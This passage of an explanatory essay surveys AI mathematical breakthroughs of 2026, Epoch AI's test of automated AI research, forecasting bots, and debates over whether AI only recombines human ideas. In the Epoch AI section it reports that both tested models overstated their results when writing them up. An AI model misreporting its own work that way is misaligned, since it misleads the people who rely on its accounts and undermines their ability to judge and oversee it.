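Other results from November 2026 came with computer-checked proofs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of its run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Human experts had not yet done the same for the Riemann proof by December.

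Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The problem concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 30 rows, a computer can find the determinant in roughly 27,000 steps, while the best general methods for the permanent take tens of billions. The theorem means that no formula can close this gap, because the number of additions and multiplications the permanent needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rows. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the most important result of the year in his field, at least for now.

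Anthropic also published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the current US standards but expects the attack to improve.

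### Where people still led or drew level

AI systems have done less well in research that needs slow experiments. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two models could invent a better way of training AI. It compared their methods with a recent one that people had invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, theirs would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

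Anyone can measure how well a training method works, so the lack of a verifier can't explain this failure. But each measurement requires training a model, so the systems got far fewer attempts than 10,000 agents get at a proof. The comparison was also rather harsh. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, while many researchers' ideas don't, and it tested older models than those that produced the autumn's proofs. Still, the result counts against the idea that AI systems can now do any task that can be scored.

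Forecasting systems can learn from outcomes, but these are noisy and arrive late. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The best bots had roughly reached the level of very good human forecasters but showed no sign yet of passing it in this comparison.

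Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams is less sure, and suggests that the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence so far falls between these two views. All the proofs came from fields where answers can be checked exactly and in much less time than it takes to find them. The systems did less well where each test was slow, expensive or noisy. None of these results involved work that has no score, such as writing a history book or a constitution.

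### Models that know only the past

Another way to test the argument is to train a model only on texts written before a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed doing this with everything people knew in 1911, to see whether the model could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen, because many of the ingredients already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed. This number would give the model something like a verifier. In general relativity the extra turn per orbit is

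6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the sun's mass, G the constant of gravitation, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing left to adjust.

Nobody appears to have run this test with a model close to the size of the best current ones. Those models learn from trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success could also be misleading, because later introductions to old books might be included in the data by mistake, or the person asking the question might reveal too much, as happened with the network that was given only two planetary positions.

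Epoch AI's experiment was a small test of this kind with a recent cut-off date, and the models mostly failed it. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method did better, which shows how much leaks matter, though even they did not fully solve the task. An open conjecture is a safer test because no existing text contains the answer. The autumn's proofs are therefore stronger evidence on this question than a rediscovery of relativity would be, except that general relativity needed new physical concepts, while a proof might need only known ones.

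### Recombining what people already knew

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still say that the machines only recombined human methods. Much of the record supports this. The Navier–Stokes proofs followed strategies that mathematicians had suggested or expected. Alpöge describes the Riemann argument as a descendant of Stepanov's, and Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Anthropic similarly described its August result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. On this reading, the machines' strengths are their knowledge of the whole literature, their speed and their persistence.

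This may well be true, but it isn't enough to defend the first premise, that a learner can reach only the level its examples show. If "level" means the problems a mathematician can solve, these systems went beyond their examples, since they solved problems nobody had solved. If it means the methods a mathematician uses, the premise may be true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a machine that uses only human methods can still prove what no human could.

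Mathematicians mostly work by recombination too. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". The second is recombination, and nobody would have discounted it if a person had found the connection.

The other reading is that this performance is already superhuman. A few million dollars would employ only a few dozen mathematicians for a year, and far more work than that had gone into the Navier–Stokes problem since 1934, so it is a weak objection that 10,000 agents should not be compared with one mathematician. A stronger objection is that the successes may be selected. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, so its system presumably failed at the others in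 the time it had. Until November, one could also suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky points out that this is much harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign.

Human guidance also complicates the evidence. Without Alpöge, Claude might not have found the Riemann proof in 2026, so that result is evidence about an expert working with a machine. Other results depended less on people. Torres relates that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But people were still choosing most of the questions. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* says that another mathematician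 had suggested the problem to him.

That limits the comparison with chess, which Buckmaster drew when he called the autumn's events a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes up his remark and asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. A chess program plays the whole game, but proving statements is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent the concepts needed to ask them, and explain the answers to each other. The evidence for superhuman performance is strong, but it covers only proving and disproving difficult statements that someone else has chosen. It refutes version (a) of the argument outside games. It is of little use in judging version (b), the claim about imitation alone, because the companies have not shown what their base models could have done without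 further training.

The sceptic's best remaining argument is that AI systems may be unable to form new concepts of the kind general relativity needed. This possible limit, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, would fit a year in which AI systems proved a great deal with existing ideas. The Riemann proof is the obvious place to look for a counterexample, but Alpöge's attempts at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Finding a new concept in the proof would make the barrier look much lower. Even if mathematicians find only old concepts, AI will have proved the Riemann hypothesis with tools that people already had but had not managed to prove it with.
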